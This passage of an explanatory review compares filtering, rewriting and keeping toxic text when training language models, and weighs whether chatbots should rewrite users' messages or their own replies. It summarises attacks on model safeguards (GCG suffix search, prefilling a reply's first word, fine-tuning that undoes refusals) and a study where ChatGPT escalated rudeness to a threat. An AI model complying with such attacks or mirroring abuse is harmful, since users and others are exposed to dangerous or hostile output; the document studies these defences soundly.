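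Trhlik and colleagues measured bias by how often a model preferred a stereotyped sentence to one that contradicted the stereotype. Deleting the toxic sentences reduced bias considerably but made the model slightly worse on tests of grammar and general knowledge. Rewriting them made the model slightly better on those tests but reduced its bias surprisingly little. The researchers suggest that Llama may have added its own style and biases to the corpus while rewriting it.

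The researchers don't test a simpler explanation. A faithful rewrite of a sexist sentence removes the rude words but keeps the stereotype, and the researchers were measuring stereotypes. If so, a less biased rewriter would not have helped much, because the bias was already in the original sentences.

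## Which makes a safer model: filtering, rewriting or keeping toxic text?

In Trhlik and colleagues' experiment, deleting toxic sentences reduced a model's stereotypes more than rewriting them did. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite order when it tested whether models went along with harmful requests. A model trained only on the safest web pages went along with more of them than one trained on everything, and adding rewritten versions of the harmful pages reduced the number. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) favours keeping toxic text, because it found that adding 4chan posts to clean training text made toxic language easier to suppress afterwards. These experiments measured different kinds of harm, so their results don't necessarily contradict each other.

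### Turning harmful pages into lessons

Maini and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion weights on educational web pages, mathematics, code and synthetic textbooks. Two programs scored each web page for harm from 0 to 5. The researchers used the higher score to decide what to do with the page, so that few harmful pages would pass as safe.

| Score | Examples from the scoring guide | Treatment |
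|---|---|---|
| 0 | Respectful text with no violence, crime or adult themes | Keep |
| 1 | Mild swearing such as "damn", mentions of alcohol | Rewrite with explanations |
| 2 | Minor personal insults, mild medical advice without a disclaimer | Rewrite with explanations |
| 3 | Stereotypes, insults to social groups, moderate violence | Rewrite with explanations |
| 4 | Slurs, extremist beliefs, encouragement of self-harm | Turn into refusals and moral lessons |
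| 5 | Hate speech, violent threats, instructions for crimes | Turn into refusals and moral lessons |

The scale covers much more than toxic language, since careless medical advice can score as high as an insult. By this guide, "This damn valve is stuck again" would score 1, and the sentence about the idiot and the tap would probably score 2.

The rewriting method, recontextualisation, adds explanations or warnings, so it changes the content as well as the tone. Llama 3.1 8B rewrote each text using one of a dozen prompts, chosen at random, for formats such as a podcast, a textbook chapter or a talk between a parent and a child. The prompts included instructions to keep the core ideas, explain why each sensitive idea is sensitive, and make every sentence safe even out of context. The sentence about the tap might become a podcast for schoolchildren that covers shutting off the valve and why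 name-calling hurts. The rewriting produced about 100 billion tokens in total.

One original is a web page about a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Duluth, Minnesota. In the rewrite, a child asks about an old picture of people hanging from trees, and a parent explains that lynchings were a painful part of the country's history and had to do with racism. The published part of the conversation conveys the moral well enough, but it adds the trees and leaves out the place and date, which someone might want to look up.

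A language model turned each page with a score of 4 or 5 into a dialogue in which a user asks for something harmful and an assistant politely refuses and explains why. A second prompt turned the dialogues into articles that teach the same lesson. These pages kept even less of their original content, little except the topic, so this is closer to replacing a text than to rewriting it.

### What each addition changed

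After pretraining, Maini and colleagues tuned all the models in the same way, using data that included examples of refusals. Every model then refused nearly all harmful requests. They next trained each model a little further on school mathematics problems and repeated the test. Businesses often train a chatbot further for their own purposes, and this can make it less likely to refuse harmful requests, even when the new material is harmless.

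The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that a model complies with. The table shows this rate after the mathematics training, along with the models' average score on nine ability tests and their score on one of these, a trivia quiz.

| Training text | Attack success rate | Average ability | Trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the original text | 38.8% | 42.8% | 35.2% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% | 34.6% |
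| The same, plus rewritten pages | 33.6% | 43.5% | 33.0% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% | not given | not given |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% | 42.9% | 33.3% |

Maini and colleagues conclude that a model which has never met unsafe material doesn't learn how to respond to it. That is plausible, and it fits with Longpre and colleagues' finding that heavily filtered models are worse at recognising toxic language. But a rise of five points is weak evidence. The rates come from four sets of harmful requests, and percentages that Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, report for the same four sets imply that they contain 320, 50, 100 and 520 requests. If the overall rate is a plain average of the four, its standard error is

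SE = ¼ · √(Σᵢ p(1 − p) / nᵢ)

where p is the rate and nᵢ the number of requests in each set. At p = 0.4 this gives 2.3 percentage points for one model and about 3.2 for the difference between two, treating their errors as independent. The five-point disadvantage of filtering could therefore be chance. The fall from 43.8% to 20.0% is far too large for that.

The rewritten pages lowered the rate by 10.2 points, the refusals by another 8.5 and the moral lessons by another 5.1. Maini and colleagues nevertheless write that moral education "brings the largest gain". The figures also depend on the order of the additions, because each was made on top of the previous ones. The moral lessons might have lowered the rate more if they had come first, when it was higher.

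It's also unclear why the rewritten pages helped. Maini and colleagues prefer to credit the warnings they contain, but the pages also bring back subjects that the safest pages hardly mention. In addition, Meta had trained Llama 3.1 8B, the chat model that wrote them, to be cautious, so a model that learns from 100 billion tokens of its prose may pick up some of that caution whatever the subject. A neutral rewrite of the tap sentence would bring back the subject but not the warning. If the warnings caused most of the improvement, ordinary detoxification would not have produced the same result.

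The benefit of the refusals is easier to explain, because they show an assistant turning down harmful requests, which is almost exactly what the test measures. A developer could add them to an unfiltered corpus too, but Maini and colleagues didn't publish a result for that combination.

### Tags on unsafe text

Adding labels gave the lowest rate. Maini and colleagues inserted a tag meaning "potentially unsafe content" at about 5% of positions in unsafe text, chosen at random. Safe text never contained the tag, so the model learned to predict it only around harmful material.

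A generation method called SafeBeam then uses the probability that the model assigns to the tag. Ordinary beam search writes several versions of a reply in parallel, extends each with likely next words, and keeps the most probable results. Before choosing which to keep, SafeBeam checks how probable the tag is as the next output after each extended version. It discards the half in which the tag is most probable and chooses among the rest as usual. If a user asks how to frighten a plumber, the tag should be more probable after a draft that begins to describe a threat than after one that suggests a written complaint, so SafeBeam would drop the threat.

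With the tags in the pretraining text, the attack success rate after mathematics training fell to about 8%. It was about 30% when Maini and colleagues added the tags only during tuning, so including them in pretraining helped. This last improvement is a point in favour of labelling, because the tags go into harmful text that the model still reads. But it is less secure than the other improvements in a model that anyone can download, since whoever runs the model can generate text in the ordinary way.

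### When to start

Several of the same researchers later tested whether to train a model on rewritten text from the start. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models of the same size on 600 billion tokens each. They started the models on safe pages only and added the rewritten pages and refusals after 0%, 20% or 60% of the training, or not at all.

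With ordinary generation, the model that saw only safe pages was the least safe of the four before tuning, and those that started at 20% or 60% were the safest. After tuning and mathematics training, a start at 20% worked best. SafeBeam, by contrast, generally worked best when the tags had been there from the start, presumably because the model had more practice predicting them. But against GCG, an attack that automatically searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply, SafeBeam worked better with a start at 20% or 60%. A developer would need to know how the finished model will generate text and which attacks to expect before choosing a starting point.

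| Start of rewritten text | Trivia | Average ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12.7% | 37.2% |
| 20% | 10.0% | 36.7% |
| 60% | 5.8% | 35.6% |
| Never | 6.0% | 36.1% |

The trivia scores are too inconsistent to be a good basis for choosing between filtering and rewriting. The model with rewritten text throughout training scored twice as high as the one without, which fits the idea that filtering loses facts and rewriting saves them. But the model that started on rewritten text 60% of the way through training, and had it in the last 240 billion tokens, did no better than the model that never saw any. In the earlier experiment, the model trained only on the safest pages scored 34.6%, slightly more than the 33.0% of the model also trained on rewritten pages. Scores near 35% in one study and at most 12.7% in the other also suggest that the two tests worked differently.

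Sam and colleagues acknowledge that a model that starts training on rewritten text earlier also sees more of it, but they argue that timing must matter too because safety didn't rise steadily with the amount. That seems right, but it doesn't separate the effect of timing from the effect of amount. Their study also has no model trained on the original text, so it compares rewriting with filtering but not with keeping the toxic text.

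### Adding 4chan on purpose

Li, Chen and colleagues started from the idea that tuning teaches a model to avoid producing toxic text but doesn't remove its ability to do so. They reasoned that if the ability remains, it might be better for the model to have a clear concept of toxicity, which its makers can then find and suppress.

A language model represents a text as long lists of numbers, and researchers often find that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of those numbers. A model has many more concepts than dimensions, so the directions have to overlap. Li, Chen and colleagues measure the overlap of concept i as

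Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, taken over all other concepts j

where vᵢ and vⱼ are directions of length 1. The value is 0 if the concept's direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it coincides with another one. If the direction for toxicity lies close to the one for, say, medicine, then pushing the model away from insults will also push it away from medical vocabulary.

The researchers first trained a toy model with four dimensions on artificial sequences, some of which were rare. The rare sequences overlapped most with others. As the researchers added more examples of them, the overlap fell towards the average of about 0.8. The same might happen with text about toxicity, which is rare in a filtered corpus.

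For the main experiment, the researchers trained OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion weights, on a fixed amount of text from the filtered web corpus C4. They added enough 4chan posts to make up 0%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the training text, and trained each version twice. Simple classifiers using the model's internal numbers recognised toxic text slightly better in the 25% version than in the version without 4chan posts, by about one percentage point on average. The 25% version also had more components that were especially good at recognising toxic text.

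These components are useful for steering, which shifts a model's internal numbers away from the toxic direction while it writes. Li, Chen and colleagues steered 30 components at three strengths, using prompts from ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts, and scored the output's toxicity from 0 to 100 with Perspective API. They also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. The last column shows the model's loss on ordinary web text (lower is better).

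| Model | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data, no treatment | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% 4chan, no treatment | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Clean data, weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 10% 4chan, weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Clean data, strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan, medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan, strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |
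| Clean data, DPO | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| 10% 4chan, DPO | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

Without detoxification, the model trained on 4chan was clearly more toxic than the clean model. With weak steering it became less toxic than the clean model, at almost the same loss. At higher strengths, comparing the two at equal strength makes the 4chan model look better than it is, because strong steering raised its loss more. Strong steering of the clean model and medium steering of the 4chan model gave about the same loss, so comparing those is fairer. The 4chan model then had less than half the clean model's toxicity on ToxiGen but slightly more on RealToxicityPrompts. The DPO results are more convincing, since the 4chan model was less toxic on both sets and the loss hardly differed. Ordinary tuning on sample conversations showed much less benefit, with ToxiGen scores of 37.6 for the 4chan model and 39.3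 for the clean one.

Under steering, toxicity was lowest when about 10% of the training data came from 4chan. It rose with larger shares but stayed below that of the clean model. DPO worked best at 10% or 15%. Li, Chen and colleagues don't recommend a fixed share and expect developers to find it by experiment. 4chan is also an extreme source. A corpus with the same share of text from mildly rude repair forums would contain far less hatred, and nobody knows whether it would teach a model as clear a concept of toxicity.

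The experiment has no control for conversational style. 4chan posts are informal conversation, which is rare in a corpus of web pages. Adding the same amount of polite chat instead would show how much of the effect comes from the toxicity itself. Neutral rewrites of the same posts, like those the Google DeepMind team made for Generative Data Refinement, would be an even better control.

### Using toxic language and complying with harmful requests

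Toxic language and compliance with harmful requests are separate failures, and a treatment of the training data could easily reduce one without changing the other. A chatbot might insult someone who asks how to poison a neighbour but refuse to help, or it might politely explain how to do it. Li, Chen and colleagues mostly measured toxic language, while Maini and colleagues mostly measured compliance with harmful requests.

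Li, Chen and colleagues ran only one test with harmful requests, using the GCG attack on 200 of them. Without steering, the attack succeeded at least 80% of the time against both models. With strong steering, it succeeded 46% of the time against the clean model and 38.5% against the 4chan model. The standard error of this 7.5-point difference is about five points, so the result is no more certain than Maini and colleagues' result for filtering.

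Both studies suggest that some exposure to harmful text is useful to a model that will be tuned afterwards. Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* that rewriting a whole document removes that exposure. Their method, developed at Meta, splits a document into a beginning and a 128-token continuation and rewrites only the continuation. If a forum thread opens with "Only an idiot unscrews a tap", the model still reads the insult but learns to continue with "before shutting off the valve" and civil advice. A chatbot has to do something similar when a user is rude to it.

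In a model with 1.4 billion weights, the method improved safety by 18.5% relative to ordinary continued training. The rewritten continuations weren't the only cause, because the model also wrote its own continuations and a second model rewarded the better ones. Still, rewriting a chatbot's training data this way makes more sense than removing all rudeness from it.

### Tests by other researchers

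Shang and colleagues compared SafeLM, the model that Maini and colleagues released, with SmolLM2, an ordinary model with the same design, after giving both the same safety tuning. Further training on mathematics raised SafeLM's attack success rate from 0.2% to 0.8% and SmolLM2's from 2.6% to 14.2%. This supports the claim that safety from pretraining lasts longer.

SafeLM also did much worse than SmolLM2 on tests of ability, averaging 27.4% compared with 48.0%. This is probably because SafeLM's training was much shorter, though Shang and colleagues treat the gap as a possible effect of safety pretraining. In Maini and colleagues' own results, their model trained on the original text scored 27.4% on the general-knowledge test MMLU, about the same as SafeLM, while SmolLM2 scored 49.6% in the new test. The difference in safety is also hard to interpret, because SafeLM and SmolLM2 differ in more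 than how their makers treated harmful pages.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) report evidence against rewriting in *Beyond Safe Data*. They invented a small world of drugs and effects so that they could control everything a model read. Statements that go from a drug to its effect, such as "drug B leads to heart failure", count as safe because a patient may need to know them. Statements that go from a harmful effect to a drug that causes it count as unsafe because they would help a poisoner. The researchers trained models with 135 million weights on different versions of the text and attacked them in two ways, by supplying the first word of the reply and by training the models further on harmless material.

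| Treatment of unsafe statements | First word supplied | After harmless training |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Rewritten with a warning | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| Deleted, with a safety verdict after each passage | 7.6% | 2.2% |

Even when the researchers deleted the unsafe statements, the model could often work them out by reversing the safe ones. Deleting every mention of a harmful effect brought both rates close to zero, but accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%. Rewriting did worse than deleting. As with threats and hateful claims, the harm is in what the text says. The rewritten statements describe the effect as dangerous but presumably still name the drug, which is the information an attacker wants.

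The experiment shows that warnings aren't always enough. It doesn't contradict Maini and colleagues' result with varied lessons, because its invented world contains no rude language and its warnings all came from a single template. The safety verdicts in the last row, like the tags in SafeLM, label text without removing it. The model learns to write a verdict after each passage and to stop if the verdict is "unsafe".

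Li, Tang and colleagues also attacked SafeLM itself by training it on harmful examples. It then complied with more than 75% of harmful requests, and with more than 60% even when using SafeBeam. Their own 1.7-billion-weight model complied with 7% as long as they could mix a few safety examples into the attacker's training data and control how the model generated text. Without these two protections, which nobody can enforce on a downloaded model, the rate was 79.5%. Rewriting and labelling evidently protect a model much better against accidental damage than against deliberate attempts to undo them. The filtering of dangerous biology in "Deep Ignorance" withstood further training better.

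Two other studies show how much the outcome depends on what developers filter and how. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) covers text about AI systems, much of which describes them as dangerous. Adding positive synthetic text worked about as well without filtering as with it, and the gap between filtered and unfiltered models "largely disappears after post-training". *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) covers medical knowledge. Models were easier to train to refuse medical questions if the filter had removed individual words or word pieces, and harder if it had removed whole documents. Toxicity may be different, according to the same study, because a model that has never learned medicine only has to notice that a question is unfamiliar, whereas toxic words also occur in harmless contexts, so the model needs examples to tell toxic uses from harmless ones.

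### Larger models

The models pretrained in these studies on rewritten text or on added 4chan posts have at most 1.7 billion parameters. No one has published a comparison of filtering, rewriting and keeping toxic text in a model as large as those that companies now sell.

The balance may shift as models get larger. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that unfiltered web text gave a lower loss than filtered text once the model was large enough and trained for long enough. This result is about prediction rather than safety, but it suggests that a large model can train on a lot of bad text without getting worse at predicting other text. If so, deleting or rewriting toxic pages would do less to improve general quality in larger models.

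Shang and colleagues transferred some of SafeLM's safety to larger models without pretraining them again. The larger model writes replies to prompts from Maini and colleagues' data and learns to imitate the probabilities SafeLM gives for each next word. After mathematics training, a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights trained this way had an attack success rate of 11.9%, compared with 16.7% after ordinary safety tuning. Its ability scores didn't fall. For a developer who already has a good model, this method is much cheaper than rewriting a corpus and pretraining a new model, though the gain is modest.

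The amount of safety text a developer adds may also have to grow with the corpus. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, gave partly trained models 500 million tokens of safety text just before tuning. The text consisted of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and criticism of them. They then measured how many refusals each model lost in later training unrelated to safety. When the safety text amounted to 1% of the earlier training, the loss was 9.1 percentage points smaller than with ordinary web text. At 0.1% it was 3.0 points smaller, though runs varied enough that the true difference could be zero, and at about 0.01% it was 0.5 points smaller. A few hundred million tokens of rewritten abuse would probably do little in a corpus of many trillions.

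### The missing experiment

Lu and colleagues' method would suit a comparison of ways to treat toxic pages, though they didn't make that comparison. They made six copies of one partly trained model with a billion weights and trained each on the same number of tokens from a different source. They then treated all the copies identically, repeating the tuning and testing with three random seeds. To check whether order mattered, they also gave two copies the same safety text and the same web text in opposite orders. The refusal rate fell by an average of 21 points in the copy that got the safety text last, and by 36 in the other. If rewritten text came earlier or later in training than the text it replaced, researchers could therefore mistake an effect of timing for an effect of rewriting.

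The copies should differ only in whether one fixed set of pages, which a classifier has flagged as toxic and people have spot-checked, is filtered out, rewritten or kept.

| What happens to the flagged pages | What the copy would show |
|---|---|
| They stay as they are | The effect of doing nothing |
| Harmless pages on the same subjects replace them | The effect of filtering |
| A rewriter makes them neutral | The effect of removing only the tone |
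| A rewriter adds explanations and warnings | The effect of recontextualisation |
| They stay, with a tag | The effect of labelling |
| Lessons based on harmless pages replace them | The effect of a cautious model's prose |

If the fourth copy were safer than the third, the warnings would be the reason. If the sixth did as well as the fourth, the toxic originals would have added nothing, and a developer could delete them and write lessons from scratch. If the first did best after tuning, Li, Chen and colleagues would be right about keeping toxic text.

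All copies should train on the same number of tokens. This takes some care because a neutral rewrite is usually a little shorter than the original, and a podcast is much longer. A second round could instead use the same number of source pages for each copy. The main comparison should use ordinary generation, with SafeBeam and steering tested separately on every copy.

No single measure captures safety, so the comparison would need several. It should measure toxic language and compliance with harmful requests, both before and after further training. It should also measure how well the model recognises insults, how well it knows facts from the flagged pages, and how often it refuses harmless requests. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, the copy with safety text also refused more harmless requests, and a classifier that looked for actual harm in the replies found little difference between the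 copies. A test that only counted refusals would have made the safety text look better than it was. People should grade a sample of the replies, and any toxicity classifier should be different from the one that flagged the pages.

This experiment is feasible. Each of Li, Chen and colleagues' training runs took less than 12 hours on 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, or under 192 processor-hours. Six copies with three seeds each would take about 3,500 processor-hours, roughly 15% of those used to train the larger of the two Common Corpus models once. Repeating the experiment at two or three larger sizes would take far more computing time, but it is the only way to see whether the order of the six copies changes as models grow.

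## Should a chatbot rewrite what its user says?

Users will still send a chatbot insults, swearing and threats, however its developers treated the training data. Rewriting these messages usually doesn't protect another reader, but there are two other reasons to do it. Language models tend to match the tone of the text they receive, so a rude message could lead to a rude or less useful reply. The company may also store the message and train a later model on it.

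Suppose a user writes, "Why is this damn tap still leaking, you useless machine?" The makers have several options.

| Option | What the model receives | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Pass it on | The original | An answer |
| Block it | Nothing | A refusal or stock reply |
| Rewrite it silently | "Why is this tap still leaking?" | An answer, with no sign of the change |
| Offer a neutral version | Whichever version the user picks | A suggestion, then an answer |
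| Send both versions | The original and the rewrite | An answer |
| Rewrite only the stored copy | The original | An answer |

There is little public evidence that any company's chatbot rewrites toxic messages before its model receives them. *Guardians and Offenders* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a review of 372 studies, lists the protective roles of language models as detection, classification, moderation and prevention. The list doesn't mention rewriting what users say. A company could be rewriting messages without outsiders noticing, but the case for silent rewriting has to rest on research models and tests of tone.

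### Toxic openings and toxic continuations

*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) introduced the standard test of how often language models produce toxic text. The researchers took 100,000 sentences from web pages, cut each in half and had language models continue the first half 25 times. OpenAI's GPT-3 produced at least one toxic continuation for 87% of the toxic openings and 50% of the non-toxic ones.

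Counting the worst of 25 attempts makes toxicity look more common than it would be for a user who sees one reply. A model with a 3% chance of producing a toxic continuation each time would have a 53% chance of producing at least one in 25 attempts. In the same test, every model produced toxic text after some harmless openings, such as those that ended in "full of" or contained an opening quotation mark. Rewriting the input would not prevent this, because these openings contain nothing toxic to rewrite.

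GPT-3 was a pretrained model that only continued text. In *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026) ran a similar test on newer models, including two pairs in which one version had further training to follow instructions.

| Model | Toxic openings | Non-toxic openings |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.8% | 20.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 62.8% | 2.6% |
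| Mistral 7B | 99.5% | 21.7% |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 79.3% | 4.7% |

The paper describes these percentages as average toxicity scores, but some are higher than its maximum scores for the same models. They are more likely the share of openings that led to at least one toxic continuation. Either way, tuning reduced the toxicity, but the tone of the opening still made a large difference. In another test, *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) reports toxic ratios of 34–40% for four small instruction-tuned models on prompts from ToxiGen, the collection of machine-written hate speech.

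However, finishing a vulgar sentence is different from answering a rude question. A model can hardly continue "Only an idiot" without insulting somebody, but it can easily answer a question about a tap that happens to include the word "idiot".

Tantucci and Culpeper (2026), in *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?*, tested something closer to conversation, using five real arguments over parking spaces. They gave ChatGPT the conversation so far and asked for the most plausible response by the next speaker. They scored each turn for rudeness, giving points for insulting phrases, rude words and the use of "you", and adjusting for length. ChatGPT's turns became ruder by about one point every 15 turns, and eventually included a threat to scratch someone's car. They were still less rude than the human turns, but 27% of them used sarcasm or another implied insult, such as "real tough guy, aren't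 you?", compared with 9% of the human turns.

This is weak evidence that a chatbot will insult a user who insults it. ChatGPT was predicting what angry strangers would say in arguments they were escalating, so ruder predictions were often accurate. But it sometimes predicted hostility where there was none. When a second driver joined one argument, she said "Excuse me" and asked the man to move. ChatGPT had predicted "Jesus, get a grip". Desmarais (2026) reports in *ChatGPT mirrors abusive language in heated conversations, study finds* that OpenAI told the news outlet Euronews that the model in the study was GPT-4o, which is no longer available.

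### Cleaning the text before the model continues

In *CMD*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model writes less toxic text if it first detoxifies its input. They argue that refusing to respond is unhelpful in settings such as mediation, where people bring their quarrels to the system. In a first experiment, they replaced the toxic parts of an opening with blanks, and the continuations became much less toxic. But when models had to find those parts themselves, the best of three found only 13% of them.

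Tang and colleagues therefore created training examples in three steps. A small classifier scores short segments of the opening and marks the toxic ones. A second program replaces the marked segments with harmless wording. The language model then writes several continuations of the cleaned opening, and Perspective API picks the least toxic. From these examples, the model learns to carry out all the steps itself. It might change "Only an idiot unscrews a tap before" to "Only a beginner unscrews a tap before" and then continue with "shutting off the valve".

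Because a clean opening can still lead to a toxic continuation, the training also includes a contrastive loss:

loss = −ln [ exp(cos(z, z⁺) / τ) / Σᵢ exp(cos(z, zᵢ) / τ) ]

Here z is the vector for the model's own text, z⁺ is the vector for the least toxic candidate, and the zᵢ are the vectors for all the candidates, including that one. Tang and colleagues set the constant τ to 1. Suppose there are two candidates, and the model's text has a cosine of 0.9 with the clean one and 0.3 with the toxic one. The loss is then 0.44. If the cosines were swapped, it would be 1.04, so training pushes the model towards the clean candidate.

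The table shows how often at least one of 25 continuations was toxic, before and after this training.

| Model | Toxic openings | Non-toxic openings |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XL | 93.0% → 9.0% | 24.0% → 3.3% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 74.5% → 9.5% | 20.9% → 3.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 79.0% → 6.0% | 24.3% → 4.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 84.5% → 7.5% | 24.7% → 4.6% |

Cleaning the opening probably accounts for only part of these large reductions. Toxicity also fell by more than 80% on the non-toxic openings, where there was little to clean. Much of the benefit may come from training on harmless continuations, which a developer could do without changing what users write. Perspective API both selected the training examples and scored the results.

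CMD changed the openings less than a program that paraphrased them in full. Its cleaned openings scored 86 out of 100 for similarity to the originals, compared with 73 for the paraphraser's. The tests measured toxicity, fluency and similarity, but not whether the model still answered the user's question.

### Does a rude question get a worse answer?

A widely discussed result suggests that rudeness makes a chatbot's answers more accurate. If it made them less accurate, rewriting could help users even when the chatbot stays polite. In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) asked GPT-4o 50 multiple-choice questions in five tones. The model answered 80.8% correctly when the questions were very polite and 84.8% when they were very rude, with openings such as "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?"

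A four-point gap on 50 questions is a difference of only two questions. In a longer paper, also called *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2026) repeated the test and found almost no gap. Accuracy was 82.2% for very polite questions and 82.6% for very rude ones. They also tried 570 questions from the general-knowledge test MMLU in seven tones, from flattery to threats. In *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Dobariya (2026) later ran another 570-question test in which the models had to reason step by step. The last two columns of the table give the lowest and highest accuracy across all seven tones.

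| Model | Neutral | Threatening | First test, all tones | Step by step, all tones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3% | 79.3% | 79.3–81.3% | 87.8–89.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 82.4% | 71.2% | 71.2–82.4% | 86.2–87.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4% | 90.7% | 89.4–90.7% | 87.7–90.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 70.9% | 64.2% | 60.5–73.0% | 85.3–88.3% |

Threats clearly lowered GPT-5-nano's performance in the first test, but the effect disappeared when the model reasoned step by step. The wording of the threats also changed between the tests, so the reasoning may not fully explain the difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite did worst when the user flattered it, and a detoxifier would not remove flattery.

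Tone had a larger effect on length. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite gave its longest answers to polite questions and its shortest to neutral ones, which were 44% shorter on average. GPT-4o gave its shortest answers to rude questions, but the rude version also told it not to "give any extra text". A careless rewriter might remove that instruction along with the insult.

Other studies also find small and inconsistent effects. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (Cai, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compared very polite, neutral and very rude questions for three models on six subjects. The models usually did slightly worse with very rude wording, by about three points in philosophy for two of them. But only four of the 54 single-subject comparisons were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about three.

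Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *No Universal Courtesy*, scored 22,500 replies from five models on qualities such as clarity and depth, on a scale from 0 to 1. In English, replies scored 0.03 higher after a polite conversation than after an impolite one. In Spanish, replies scored 0.045 and 0.068 higher with two kinds of rude wording than with friendly politeness. In Hindi, the researchers found no reliable effect. They excluded slurs and hate speech, so their results apply to everyday rudeness.

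None of these studies compared a toxic message with a detoxified version of it. Most placed an insult before an intact question, whereas a rewriter can damage the question itself. If neutral wording raised accuracy from 80% to 82%, but the rewriter garbled 3% of the questions so badly that the model got them wrong, accuracy would be 0.97 × 82%, or about 79.5%, slightly worse than with no rewriting. In Logacheva and colleagues' human evaluation, even the best rewriter failed to keep the meaning of 7.5% of its sentences. Newer rewriters may do better, but the possible gain is small enough for a few errors to cancel it.

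### What silent rewriting can destroy

The more serious errors occur when the toxic words are the information the model needs. The rewrites in this table are invented, but a rewriter designed to achieve a low toxicity score could plausibly produce them.

| The user writes | The model receives | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm so damn done with everything, not just this tap." | "I am frustrated with this tap." | A possible sign of despair |
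| "Help me write to the plumber. If he won't refund me, I'll burn his van." | "Help me ask the plumber for a refund." | The threat |
| "My boss calls me a stupid cow every morning. Is that harassment?" | "My boss criticises me every morning. Is that harassment?" | The evidence of abuse |
| "Translate into Spanish: 'Only an idiot unscrews a tap first.'" | "Translate into Spanish: 'Don't unscrew the tap first.'" | The insult that the user wanted to understand or convey |
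| "Does 'Only an idiot would do that' break our forum's rules?" | "Does 'I wouldn't do that' break our forum's rules?" | The comment that needs a decision |

In every case the model could give a sensible answer to a message the user didn't send. The model might tell the employee that criticism from a boss isn't harassment, and the employee would have no way of knowing that it never received the insult. The forum moderator would approve a comment that breaks the rules.

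A user's anger matters even when nobody is in danger. Under OpenAI's 2025 guidelines, which Tantucci and Culpeper quote, the assistant should "recognize the user's situation and emotional state". A model can't do that if another program has removed the emotion. In Chen and Chen's study of polished messages, mildly and extremely hostile messages became hard to tell apart, which suggests that this is a real risk.

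Silent rewriting would also affect some users more than others. If a classifier with the usual biases chose which messages to rewrite, it would more often change inoffensive messages from speakers of African American English and from people who wrote something like "I'm a gay man", an example from Gehman and colleagues.

### Keeping the original and asking the user

Sending the model both the original message and the neutral version would prevent most of these losses. The model could take the question from the neutral version and check the original for threats, quotations and signs of distress. But the toxic text would still be in the prompt, where it could influence the tone of the reply, so this would lose part of the supposed benefit. A capable model may not need the neutral version, since it can separate the complaint about the tap from the insult on its own. Telling the model to stay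 polite whatever the user writes would be simpler to try first.

Offering the user a neutral version solves the problem of consent, although people may overlook the subtle shifts in opinion that AI editing can introduce. For an ordinary question the offer would mostly be a nuisance, because someone already annoyed about a tap would have to approve a politer complaint. It makes more sense when the chatbot is passing the message to another person, such as the plumber, or mediating in a dispute, because the wording then affects someone else and the sender has a reason to care about it.

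If a company is concerned only with what a later model will learn, it can leave the live conversation alone and rewrite the stored copy. Shao and colleagues' experiments with stored hate speech suggest that training on rewritten text can make a model less toxic. Rewriting the stored copy also doesn't have to delay replies, and the company can check samples and discard bad rewrites. The company should still get users' consent to the rewriting, because someone who agrees to share a conversation for training has not necessarily agreed to let the company attribute different words to them.

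It may also be better to keep the user's rude words in the stored copy so that the model learns to respond civilly to rudeness. Tan and colleagues did the same with the toxic beginnings of documents. A developer could keep "you useless machine" and rewrite the chatbot's reply only if it was toxic.

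## Should a chatbot rewrite its own toxic replies or block them?

A chatbot's makers have a last chance to deal with toxic text after the model drafts a reply and before the user reads it. Unlike a user's message, the draft has no human author whose words a rewrite could misrepresent, so the makers can also discard it and have the model write another. Dale made a similar point in 2021, noting that in small talk a reply's relevance matters more than preserving a particular meaning. But a toxic draft that contains useful advice, such as how to fix a pipe, may be worth rewriting.

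A system that checks replies works roughly like this:

1. The model drafts a reply, and the system holds it back.
2. A classifier or a second language model scores the draft, preferably together with the conversation, since "Yes, all of them" can be harmless or hateful depending on the question.
3. If the score is low enough, the system sends the draft.
4. If the score is too high, the system blocks the draft, has the model write a new one, or has a rewriter edit it.
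5. The system scores the new version as well. If several versions fail, the user gets a stock answer.

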